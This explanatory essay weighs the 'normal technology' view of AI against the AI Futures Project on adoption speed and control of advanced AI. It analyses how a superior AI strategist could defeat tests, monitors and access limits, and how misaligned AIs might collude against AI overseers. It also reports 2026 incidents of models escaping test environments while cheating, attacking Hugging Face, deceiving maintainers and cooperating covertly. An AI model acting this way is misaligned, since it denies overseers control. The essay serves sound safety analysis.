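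Safety concerns slow early adoption most where mistakes are serious. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases doctors had already spotted. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals based on predictions of outcomes such as crime or child maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical techniques that are decades old, and they found none that used transformers, the design behind today's language models.

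Adaptation is the slowest and least predictable stage, because it often requires many people to change together. Factory owners who redesigned their plants around electricity also had to give workers more autonomy, and to hire and train them differently. In their later guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious and enormous cost of not modernising it. They add that earlier technology has already sped up many of the tasks AI is good at, so the remaining bottlenecks tend to be outside constraints such as regulations.

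### Why deployment is not diffusion

A company can make a new capability available to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor insist that diffusion depends on how many people use it, for how long and for what, not on how many have access to it.

The figures in "AI as Normal Technology" are now dated, but they show how far use lagged behind adoption. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. The paper cites a study that estimated the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range are a quarter of the corresponding share of hours, so the estimate amounts to assuming that people get 25% more done in the hours when they use AI.

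Their other figure is from 2025. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model for the user, and use of the thinking models rose sharply. This supports the claim that products matter as well as capabilities, since the thinking models were already available. But a developer can sometimes remove a barrier with a single release, as OpenAI did here, and the harder barriers are those that no developer controls.

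The most familiar evidence that AI spreads quickly is ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* treats this as a clear example of speedy adoption and concludes that people are taking up AI faster than they took up most technologies in history. Narayanan and Kapoor object to a popular chart that compares those two months with the early growth of other services. Facebook and Instagram were of little use until a person's friends had joined, Spotify began by invitation only, and Netflix required a subscription. They also note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users, once the curious had tried it. Two months is also too short for people to reorganise their work.

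Narayanan and Kapoor do accept that AI's arrival *feels* faster. At first they dismissed the feeling as a bias, since any change feels bigger while we are living through it, but they later decided it had a real cause. People who got the internet in the 1990s often waited years for computers to become affordable, and by then they had tried it at work or at a friend's house. Now a new AI capability reaches everyone at once, so everyone has to keep deciding whether to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor think removing the wait has probably sped up diffusion slightly, while making it seem much faster.

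### The boldest adopters

Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, thinks "AI as Normal Technology" focuses on the wrong adopters. Hospitals and courts are among the most cautious, and he expects the most aggressive to set the pace. His example is Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. In the summer of 2025, after an untested update, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted abuse for hours. The company took it down briefly and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear of small errors delays technology for decades.

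He also thinks that language models avoid most of the barriers that held back older tools. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff. A doctor can consult a chatbot without asking anyone's permission. Alexander, a doctor, says that he and a growing number of his colleagues type in treatment plans and ask whether they have missed anything.

Both sides cite surveys of how doctors use AI. Alexander cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Most doctors in that survey used AI for something, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The two figures differ by a factor of six, but they come from about the same time and the doctors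 were using the same chatbots, so a disagreement about capability can't explain the gap. The surveys probably sampled different groups of doctors and used different questions. A better survey would measure how often a representative sample of doctors consult AI, and how often its answer changes what they do.

Alexander's other figures have the same limitation, because they count anyone who uses AI at all. Adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year, according to one 2024 study, and 62% of programmers in a survey by the website Stack Overflow already used AI to help with coding. He replies that hours are a poor measure too, because people spend only a few minutes a week on Amazon, yet it has transformed shopping. He prefers to look at what users are willing to pay. He is right that a short use can matter a great deal, but this also means that we can't judge the size of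 AI's effects from either the number of users or the hours they spend.

### Adoption and output by 2026

Later versions of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, the study behind the 40% figure, are more favourable to Alexander. One estimates that AI assisted with 1% to 5% of American work hours in late 2024 and finds that workers had taken it up as fast as the personal computer. The journal version raises the range to 1% to 7% and finds that they took it up faster than the personal computer. The top of that range is twice what Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. But only 10% of workers used AI every workday, and the time they reported saving came to 1.4% of all work hours, an average of about half an hour per worker in a 40-hour week.

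Whether AI is spreading faster than computers did depends on what we count. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts AI adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than for the personal computer or the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to such comparisons in 2025. A computer was expensive, while anyone can open a chatbot for free, so a person who bought a computer probably meant to use it heavily. They thought AI might even be spreading more slowly than computers did if measured by hours of use.

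Evidence on how many hours people spend using AI remains poor. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* concludes from limited data that individuals are probably using language models much more intensely than before, though only a small fraction regularly use the reasoning modes. According to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, nearly 90% of users report using generative AI every week, but only a quarter use it every day. In recent surveys, Gallup and the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that its use for work was still rising towards 50%, while Hartley and colleagues found that it had fallen.

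The effect of AI use on output is also unclear. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, finds a growing number of studies in which AI makes individual workers more productive, but no clear effect yet in aggregate data. One reason may be that workers outside experiments don't know how to use the tools well. The economist Robert Solow noticed a similar gap with computers in 1987. If that precedent holds, gains will follow once firms reorganise, but firms seem slow to do so. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs found investment in reorganising work growing more slowly than during the computing boom of the 1990s, and lagging further behind investment in hardware. Official statistics may miss some of this spending, since an Atlanta Fed survey implies about $280 billion of it in 2026. Goldman thinks the lag is real even after allowing for that.

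Some workers are also resisting AI. In an April survey of 2,400 office workers that Fortune cites, 29% admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Both firms behind the survey have a commercial interest in AI adoption, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the survey points to a barrier to adoption that a more capable model might make worse, if workers resist because they expect AI to replace them.

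In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor said they were working on a detailed analysis of the speed of diffusion. When they replied to Derek Thompson in May 2026, he had already agreed that their account of the labour market had held up so far. He had noted that economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But AI 2027 also predicts that most people will keep their jobs until strong AGI arrives, so we can't use these figures to judge which side is right about what happens after that.

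Data on current AI use help to separate the dispute about diffusion from the one about capability. Researchers can test today's models, count their users and ask those users what they do, but the two sides interpret the results in opposite ways. Alexander sees a technology that millions of people have adopted against company policy, while Narayanan and Kapoor see one that most people use briefly and for minor tasks. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that more evidence seems only to make each side more certain. Even if we knew exactly how capable AI will be in 2035, we still wouldn't know how many doctors let it influence their decisions in 2024, or whether that number should count as fast adoption.

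### The first dangerous use and the last job

Both sides could be right about the speed of adoption if they are asking about different adopters. Cotra and Narayanan came close to agreeing on this in their dialogue. Cotra said that Narayanan was asking when AI will have replaced every last job, which depends on the most conservative adopters in fields like medicine and law, while she was asking when AI will first have explosive consequences anywhere. She was especially worried about harmful and illegal uses, because regulation and people's preferences would not hold these back the way they hold back helpful ones.

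A simple model shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose n organisations each take up a technology independently, with the same chance of doing so every year, and that the average wait is m years. Then the expected times are:

first adopter: m / n

last adopter: m × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

In an invented example, 100 organisations wait an average of ten years before adopting a technology. The first adopts after about five weeks, half have adopted after about seven years, and the last adopts after about 52 years. With 1,000 organisations, the first adopts within four days and the last after about 75 years. So in a larger economy, the first adoption comes earlier and the last comes later, and none of this depends on how capable the technology is. Real organisations copy each other, which would probably bring the last ones in sooner.

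Productivity figures reflect what most of the economy is doing, so they depend on the middle and late stages of AI's spread. Cotra's concern could come true in the early stage, but only if a single early adopter can have very large effects without waiting for the rest. Alexander thinks the AI laboratories, the government and the military can each do this.

Alexander's best example is the AI laboratories. They are skilled at using AI, face little regulation and already use their newest models internally, so the obstacles that slow a hospital's adoption of AI hardly apply to the AI-assisted research that would lead to superintelligence. For the government, he cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. He also mentions the tariffs that President Trump announced in April 2025. The formula behind them made little sense, but it matched what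 four popular chatbots recommended when people asked how to calculate tariffs. The administration denied having used AI and wouldn't say who had done the calculation.

Even if the story is true, it doesn't quite support Alexander's larger argument. It would show that early adoption by powerful people can matter, because one official, in one session, would have used AI to help set policy for the world's largest economy without anyone redesigning a workflow. But the effects would have come from the president's power to impose tariffs, and a person with a spreadsheet could have produced the same formula. The episode therefore wouldn't show that early adoption matters more when AI is more capable.

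Alexander's evidence for military adoption is that the Defense Department signed contracts together worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025. "AI 2027" had predicted this for late 2026. Signing a contract is an early step in adoption, and he admits that outsiders don't know the details of how the military uses AI. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their essay, so they made no prediction about it that he could refute.

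Narayanan replied to Cotra that, whatever happens inside AI companies, the effects on the rest of the world will be gradual. When she pressed him on harmful uses, he asked to discuss them one at a time. He thought the world was in a fairly good position on cyberattacks and a terrible one on pandemics, with or without AI. He and Kapoor have since accepted that slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold back criminals. They have therefore conceded Cotra's point about the first dangerous use, at least where the users are criminals.

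### Does capability predict effects?

Radiology was an early test of whether we can predict AI's effect on jobs from its abilities. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously do the job better within five years. Official projections now show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan finds this striking because nobody has explained the growth by identifying a skill at which radiologists outperform AI. He suggests that jobs may be more than bundles of tasks. If he is right, we couldn't predict which jobs will disappear even if we had a complete list of what AI can do.

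Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is a broader test, because he wrote it in 2021 and forecast both the technology and its social effects. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his social predictions were mostly wrong, even about the direction of change. They say Kokotajlo conceded this in a podcast with one of them. So he foresaw the capabilities unusually well but still couldn't work out their effects. Other people also misjudged the social effects of AI. Few expected AI companions, or the delusions that some users developed after long conversations with flattering chatbots, and the AI-manipulated elections that many had predicted did not happen.

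This is one essay by one person, and the verdict comes from his opponents, even if he accepted it. The American export controls he foresaw were a political reaction to AI, so they count in favour of his social forecasts. His mistakes show that social effects are hard to predict, not that they are slow. If forecasting capability well helps little in predicting its effects, then a prediction of gradual change is uncertain too, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody knows what will happen even in the next three to five years. The test also covers only the years when both sides expected AI to be normal. AI 2027 could still maintain that effects become easier to predict once AI is capable enough to overcome any obstacle.

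### Whether superintelligence would remove the barriers

That reply describes the main way diffusion could depend on capability after all. Alexander admits that industry will be slower than the laboratories, especially where it has to build robots and refit factories. But he expects superintelligence to help with the paperwork as well as the engineering, and AI companies to use it to influence the bureaucracies that stand in their way. On this view, we can learn little from today's barriers about how long they will last. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, takes the opposite view in a piece that Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) discusses. The firm accepts that AI may improve itself, but denies that this makes people and institutions adopt it any faster.

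Whether more capable AI would overcome the barriers to adoption probably depends on the barrier. Some are partly technical. A more reliable AI needs less checking, and one that asks good questions could learn an office's unwritten rules much as a new employee does. Narayanan accepts some of this. When Cotra asked him about a general assistant that could send emails and book flights without special setup, he said he would significantly change his evaluation if one worked well by 2025 or 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the guide, where he and Kapoor write that capability improvements won't overcome the barriers to diffusion, though they may mostly mean the later barriers, such as laws and the structure of organisations.

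Other barriers exist because people want them. Doctors face malpractice suits, professional codes and medical device regulation, and patients would object if these disappeared. An AI would need strategic capability to persuade legislators and the public to remove them. Air traffic control suggests that persuasion may not be enough. The people in charge already know that their technology is out of date, but replacing it takes money, agreement among many organisations and a way to switch systems while planes are flying. A superhuman strategist might be very good at arranging such a deal, but the parties would still have to accept it and carry it out.

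Competition can also cancel the gains from better AI. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of legal services, where opposing law firms that both use AI to work faster produce more legal work without much benefit to society. In this case AI spreads quickly but its economic effects remain small, however capable it becomes.

If Narayanan came to believe that a laboratory would have a superhuman strategist by 2030, he would have reason to expect the technical barriers to fall sooner, but this alone wouldn't persuade him that people would let it make their decisions. Cotra described evidence that might, asking him to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that staff had begun to defer to AI across broad areas, let it work at the level of a team leader, and trust it with purchasing and large sums of money. He said this would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.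 It would be evidence about adoption as much as capability, since it would show what people do when a very capable AI is available to them.

If Alexander instead became convinced that superintelligence is impossible, he would have to give up the claim that it will remove the remaining barriers, and he would lose most of his reason for caring about adoption inside the laboratories. But he would have no reason to withdraw what he wrote about doctors, lawyers and programmers, because he based it on the chatbots of 2025. He and Narayanan would still disagree about how fast those chatbots were spreading.

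## Whether people and institutions can control AI more capable than they are

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep advanced AI from doing serious harm even if nobody solves alignment. The AI Futures Project agrees about AI roughly as capable as people, but expects control to fail against AI that is much better at strategy. The dispute comes closer to a single question about capability here than anywhere else. But answering that question would not settle whether competing companies and governments would keep power from an AI that could help them win.

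### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor describe two steps by which AI could lead to disaster. AI may gain power as it becomes more capable, and with enough power it may escape human control. People who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to align AI in the hope that it will use its power well. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable AI from gaining that power.

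Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect alignment to be the main safeguard, partly because a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email, for example, could be used for marketing or fraud. A model that knew more about the user could judge better, but it would need access to private data, which would make the model more powerful and expose more data to theft. They also reject the opposite extreme of having a person approve everything the AI does, because they expect that the person would start approving actions without checking them, or that the company would lose to a less careful competitor.

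Most of the controls they recommend lie between these extremes. Auditors can test a system before release and periodically afterwards, and monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. Under the principle of "least privilege", from computer security, each system gets only the access it needs for its task. Engineers can also make a system stop automatically when it crosses a limit, or make its actions reversible.

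Suppose a company uses AI to pay its suppliers. The company could allow only payments below £1,000 to suppliers on an approved list, have a separate program flag unusual patterns, and hold each payment for a day so that a manager can cancel it. Managers would also keep control of the list. None of these measures requires the AI to have good intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor count such financial controls among the layers of protection against misaligned AI.

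Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to hand over important decisions only after an AI has proved itself on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with a factory. An AI might instead behave well in tests to gain power later. They call this kind of deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, use other AI to look for signs of deception, and add further defences outside the model. In their guide, they write that control without alignment doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthroughs.

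### Assuming that every model can escape

Cotra counts surviving in the wild and avoiding shutdown among the AI abilities she worries about most. In their dialogue, Narayanan answered that we should assume every model can escape from its developer and copy itself. He meant this partly as a conservative assumption, not as a finding about the models of 2025. If safety depends on a model being unable to escape, one mistake about its abilities is enough to remove the protection.

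He also thinks many proposed safety measures make society more fragile. They are meant to prevent some dangerous state entirely, so nobody gets practice handling a milder version of it. When such a measure fails, it fails all at once, and people face a very capable escaped model without having built up what he calls an "immune system". If weaker models had been spreading all along, defenders could have improved their methods as the models improved.

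Cotra pointed out that this assumes that defenders who practise at every stage will keep up with attackers, and that there will be a clear warning if they don't. Narayanan agreed that he holds both assumptions. He added that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people hadn't measured the right things.

There is some precedent for defenders keeping up. In their 2026 reply to Derek Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan note that automated tools have found security flaws for years on a scale no person could match. The tools were freely available and became a core part of defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do. They admit that the internet's early years were painful, and that teenagers could take down major websites. To measure whether defenders are still keeping up, Narayanan would like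 to see more contests like one that DARPA, the American military's research agency, ran until 2016, in which automated systems attacked each other and defended themselves within seconds.

But a tool that searches for flaws has no plans of its own, so this history covers superhuman skill at a narrow task but not superhuman strategy. A misaligned AI that could plan well would have a reason to avoid small failures until it was strong enough to overcome human control, because each failure would lead people to tighten their controls. People would then get the warning that Narayanan expects only if they caught the AI deceiving them, which gets harder as the AI gets better at strategy.

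### Defending against an intelligence service

Alexander's objection to relying on control starts from a joke about computer security by the computer scientist James Mickens. Mickens divides your possible enemies into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, and everyone else. He says a good password and some caution about strange emails will probably protect you from everyone else, but nothing you do to your computer will protect you from Mossad, because it will find a way around the computer.

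Writing for the AI Futures Project, Alexander argues that ordinary computer security depends on assumptions we rarely notice, all of which a hostile superintelligence could break. We assume that some of our tools, such as spam filters, aren't working against us, that our enemies won't spend a state's resources on attacking us in particular, and that even a hacker who is never caught can't overturn the laws against hacking.

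Organisations that face a hostile state check their employees' loyalty as well as securing their computers. The CIA presumably has excellent computer security, but it still has to worry that some of its employees are Russian spies. Alexander sees these loyalty checks as the equivalent of alignment. He compares Narayanan and Kapoor's proposal to using a secure web connection against Mossad, and his own side's to not making Mossad want to kill us.

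He does think control suits the early stages, when AI is close to human level, and calls it invaluable for gaining time to find something better. In the less disastrous ending of *AI 2027*, humanity survives partly because of a mediocre control system.

The comparison with Mossad is persuasive about loyalty but doesn't show that control is hopeless. Intelligence agencies expect vetting to miss some spies, so they also limit what each officer can see. And Mossad is dangerous because it has a budget, agents in many countries and a government's permission to use them, as well as clever staff. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that an AI with Mossad's skill but none of its resources wouldn't be as dangerous. The AI Futures Project would presumably answer that a good enough strategist can acquire resources by earning money or recruiting people. That answer assumes strategic capability well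 beyond ours.

### Whether AI can check other AI

Several of the controls Narayanan and Kapoor recommend use AI to monitor other AI, such as having a language model judge whether another system's proposed action is safe. Cotra doubts that people can simply rely on this, because misaligned AIs might coordinate against humans. Alexander makes the same objection to relying on AI for defence, citing the ending of *AI 2027* in which humans lose control. In that ending, the United States and China use misaligned AIs to defend against each other, and the AIs make a deal between themselves.

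Safeguards offer much less protection if they can fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has three safeguards, each of which misses a tenth of an AI's dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But if two of the safeguards are AIs that side with the system they are watching, only the third works, and a tenth of the dangerous actions get through. Adding more AI overseers wouldn't help if they would all side with the system too.

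Misaligned AIs wouldn't necessarily cooperate, since their goals may conflict with each other's as well as with people's. Copies of the same model are a greater worry because they share any flaws from training. Alexander accepts that defence might be possible if only some AIs were misaligned, but he fears that without a concerted effort all of them will be. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest having simpler, more reliable AI oversee more capable AI. A simpler overseer is less likely to be able to conspire, but more likely to miss what a more capable system is doing.

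### Two versions of the claim

When Narayanan and Kapoor claim that people can control advanced AI, they could mean that AI will never be better at strategy than people who use AI, or that people can control even an AI that is better at strategy by refusing to give it power.

Some passages in the texts that present AI as normal technology make control depend on a limit to what AI can do. The original essay, "AI as Normal Technology," says the control problem is much more tractable if it is right that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people with AI assistance, especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern. The later guide treats the claim that superintelligence is incoherent or impossible as a premise of its arguments about both the economy and safety.

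In discussing the step from capability to power, "AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely and calls it irrelevant whether they become superhuman. It argues that people can still keep "arbitrarily capable" AI from gaining enough power to cause a catastrophe. The guide adds that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to AI systems, and describes this view as a prescription as much as a prediction, which makes control depend on what people decide to do.

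In the most consistent interpretation, "AI as Normal Technology" proposes withholding power from AI and argues that this will be fairly easy because AI's strategic skill is limited. AI could become arbitrarily good at mathematics or programming and still be no better than trained people at persuasion. If this is what the paper means, its passage about arbitrarily capable AI doesn't cover an AI that is better than people at strategy.

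Suppose they conceded that a superior strategist is coming. Each of their controls would then have a specific weakness:

| Control | What has to be true for it to work | How a superior strategist might defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | The AI behaves in tests as it will later | By recognising tests and behaving well in them |
| Monitoring | Someone can recognise a harmful action | By taking steps that each look harmless |
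| Limits on access | Nobody grants wider access without good reason | By persuading someone that there is a good reason |
| Reversible actions | People notice the harm in time to undo it | By delaying the visible harm |
| Human decision rights | People understand what they are deciding | By giving advice that nobody can check |

None of these weaknesses makes control impossible. Even a brilliant AI strategist can't do much without money, machines or anyone to talk to. But an AI that isolated would also be useless, so its owners would at least ask it for advice, and it would gain power if that advice influenced them. After the concession, Narayanan and Kapoor could still argue that control without alignment is possible. They would have to give up the claim that such control isn't particularly hard, because they would have lost their reason for believing it.

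The AI Futures Project would have to give up even more to make the opposite concession, because it would have to accept limits on AI's speed and numbers as well as its quality. It already accepts that control might work indefinitely if AI stayed limited. But Alexander writes that even if superintelligence is impossible, we will still face beings as capable as the brightest humans that think many times faster and that companies can mass-produce. A thousand AI strategists of ordinary human ability, working without sleep, could overwhelm the people watching them.

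### The escapes of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI companies learned how well they could control systems that were not yet superhuman at strategy. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an attack on its systems and said that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole attack. *Despots, DSA Fines, and an 'Autonomous' AI Attack* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced a few days later that the attacker was a combination of its own models. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could test their abilities. AI Safety Newsletter's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the models escaped from the test environment while trying to cheat.

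Other cases followed. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems, according to the AI governance company Holistic AI (2026). In July, the UK AI Security Institute counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainers of a real software project. The attempt failed, but the institute's monitoring caught it only after it had begun. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three of the summer's incidents at the second level of its scale for loss of control, and stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did.

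Anthropic's figure amounts to about one incident in 47,000 runs, and the British institute's to about one in 12. The tests were too different to compare, and neither rate measures how AI behaves in ordinary use. Still, rare failures become routine when enough agents are running. Even at Anthropic's rate, a company that ran a million such tests a day would see about 21 incidents daily.

These incidents count against the claim that control isn't particularly hard. The companies involved know more about AI than almost any other organisation, and they were testing for these dangers, but the models still got out. If these companies can't contain today's agents, they have little reason to expect to contain more capable ones. Alexander had already cited the untested Grok update to argue that Narayanan and Kapoor expect too much caution from AI companies.

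The normal-technology side can answer that the companies hadn't applied the controls it recommends. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, compares the incidents to a virus escaping from a laboratory and concludes that the developers are not using sufficient controls. Some of the usual safeguards were missing because the tests required their removal. According to the news digest *AI Weekly* (2026), Anthropic ran its evaluations without the safety filters it uses on public models and found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that every company that uses agents should rethink how it secures them.

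Narayanan's argument about fragility fits the events well. He had advised everyone to assume that models could escape, and the models that did escape were still weak enough for Hugging Face to detect. The escape also led to better preparation. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's leading models to defend itself and had to turn to Chinese ones. Frustration over this helped create an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations that will share open defensive tools. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that training models to refuse security work would deprive defenders of useful tools while determined attackers found their own.

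Cotra's worry also gained some support. AI Safety Newsletter's *OpenAI Agents Covert Cooperation* reports that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating without any human noticing. OpenAI researchers gave more details of the attack in a talk at the Black Hat USA security conference on 5 August, while the investigation was still under way.

This kind of cooperation falls far short of a conspiracy to remove human control, and none of these reports describes an AI overseer siding with the agents it was meant to watch. But the agents did work together without anyone noticing, and a company that uses one agent to check another assumes that the two can't coordinate secretly.

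The summer's incidents did not settle the dispute about controlling AI more capable than people. The agents were good at hacking, but nobody has shown that they were better strategists than the people who were supposed to contain them. Both sides think control is the right approach for systems like these. The incidents do show that a company can know how to control a system and still fail to do so, even when it has strong reasons to be careful.

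### Whether anyone would withhold the power

After the attack, OpenAI stopped training the unreleased model involved while its researchers worked on a more secure test environment, *AI Weekly* reported. As OpenAI widened its investigation, it also found evidence that other agents had escaped their test environments, though they reportedly stayed within its network. Anthropic said it was commissioning an outside review from METR.

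OpenAI's pause is evidence that a company with strong competitors will sometimes stop work on a valuable system. It supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that what people decide matters as much as what AI can do. But OpenAI paused only after an attack on another company, and it had not yet released the model. Pausing a model in training is also easier than taking decisions away from an AI that customers, managers or generals already depend on.

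Narayanan and Kapoor expect markets to reward caution because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Their example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as cautious, leads the field. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and was due to close in 2025. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Where markets fail, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on regulation, which ended races to the bottom in steamboats, mining and meatpacking.

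They also give social media as a case in which neither markets nor regulators did enough. Companies have competed to make their feeds more compelling, and regulators have been slow to respond. When a car crashes, everyone can see what happened and which company is responsible, but researchers still disagree about what social media does to people. An AI that gained influence by giving its owners excellent advice would probably be more like social media. There would be no visible accident, so the owners would have no obvious reason to stop using it, and companies would have a commercial motive to hand over more decisions. Narayanan already expects executives to depend on AI in this way eventually. Managers could keep the formal right to make every decision and still do whatever the AI recommends.

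Narayanan and Kapoor compare governments' incentives on AI to their incentives on nuclear power. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, because an accident at a power station mostly hurts the country that built it. The two expect the same risk to discourage governments from rushing unsafe AI into use. But their argument excludes military AI, where a superior strategist would be most valuable. Alexander replies that armed forces depend on the same companies that make civilian AI, so military competition will stop governments from controlling those companies as strictly as they should.

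A more capable AI would be harder to restrain, because its owner would give up more by restraining it. Narayanan and Kapoor list exceptional competitive benefits among the conditions under which their optimism about safety might fail, and an AI that was a superior strategist would offer such benefits. But capability doesn't settle the institutional question, since two people could agree that such an AI will exist in 2032 and still disagree about whether companies, regulators and armies would restrain it. Kapoor and Narayanan's own account of the American government is discouraging. Before the July attack, they complained that it had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers.

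## How each side weighs uncertain risks, liberty and early action

Governments must decide how to handle AI before anyone knows whether companies and armies would restrain an AI that is better at strategy than people. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to avoid restrictions based only on forecasts, and to build up society's defences in the meantime. The AI Futures Project thinks a government that waits for firmer evidence may get it too late. The two sides would still partly disagree even if they gave the same probability of a catastrophe, because they differ over how much harm a restriction does and how much evidence is needed to justify it.

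### The objection to risk probabilities

A common way to choose a policy under uncertainty is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Narayanan and Kapoor think this method fails for AI catastrophe because nobody can supply the probabilities. An insurer can estimate a driver's chance of an accident from records of similar past cases, and a poker player can calculate her chance of a flush from a precise model of the game. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, describes these estimates as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification".

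They also doubt the rest of the calculation. Nobody can reliably measure the benefits people lose when a policy makes AI less available, and a restriction meant to reduce the risk might increase it. How bad extinction would be also depends on moral values. Some people think it would be unfathomably bad because it would prevent all the lives that might have followed, and on that view even a tiny probability of extinction can outweigh everything else.

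Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor don't apply this standard everywhere. They worry that AI will erode social trust, though nobody has a precise model of that either. He is right that we can't require a precise model before worrying about a risk. But we could require better evidence before restricting people's freedom to reduce that risk, which is closer to what Narayanan and Kapoor are asking for.

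A government that refuses to give a number still has to choose. If it leaves AI companies alone, it acts as though it expects this to do less harm than stepping in. Narayanan and Kapoor try to avoid the problem by preferring robust policies, meaning ones that help, or at least do no damage, even if Narayanan and Kapoor's main assumptions are wrong. Most of their recommendations are robust. But they also recommend, cautiously and for now, that governments promote competition through open models, which anyone can download and modify. They acknowledge that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. The recommendation makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, so it relies on a rough probability.

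### Asteroids and nuclear wars

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. By "speculative" they mean that the true probability might be zero, and that observation or research could tell us whether it is. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course to hit or it wasn't, so the 2% reflected the limits of their measurements, and further measurements settled the matter. An estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different because most of the uncertainty is about events that haven't happened yet, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

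By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. Narayanan and Kapoor classify misalignment as speculative too, because the argument that it is a risk rests on assumptions about how AI systems work and how people use them, and researchers can investigate those assumptions.

Alexander calls the distinction incoherent, because forecasters can't agree on the risk of nuclear war either. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. Two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. There has been one nuclear conflict in 80 years, but no reasonable forecaster would rely on that base rate alone. It would stay the same even if Putin announced on live television that he was starting a nuclear war and pressed the button. Someone who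 knew the future would give both nuclear war and AI catastrophe a probability of either 0% or 100%.

This shows that nuclear forecasts are subjective, but it doesn't make the category incoherent. The definition only requires people to know that the risk of nuclear war isn't zero, not how large it is. Nearly everyone accepts that the risk isn't zero, but people disagree about whether a misaligned AI could ever cause a catastrophe.

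But calling a risk speculative is no reason to treat it as small. Astronomers responded to the 2% chance of impact by measuring the asteroid's path more carefully. If they couldn't have done this before 2032, governments would have had to consider preparing for an impact. The asteroid example therefore supports doing research first only when the research can finish in time. For AI, that depends partly on how soon a dangerous system might exist, which is a question about capability.

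### The lesson of early 2020

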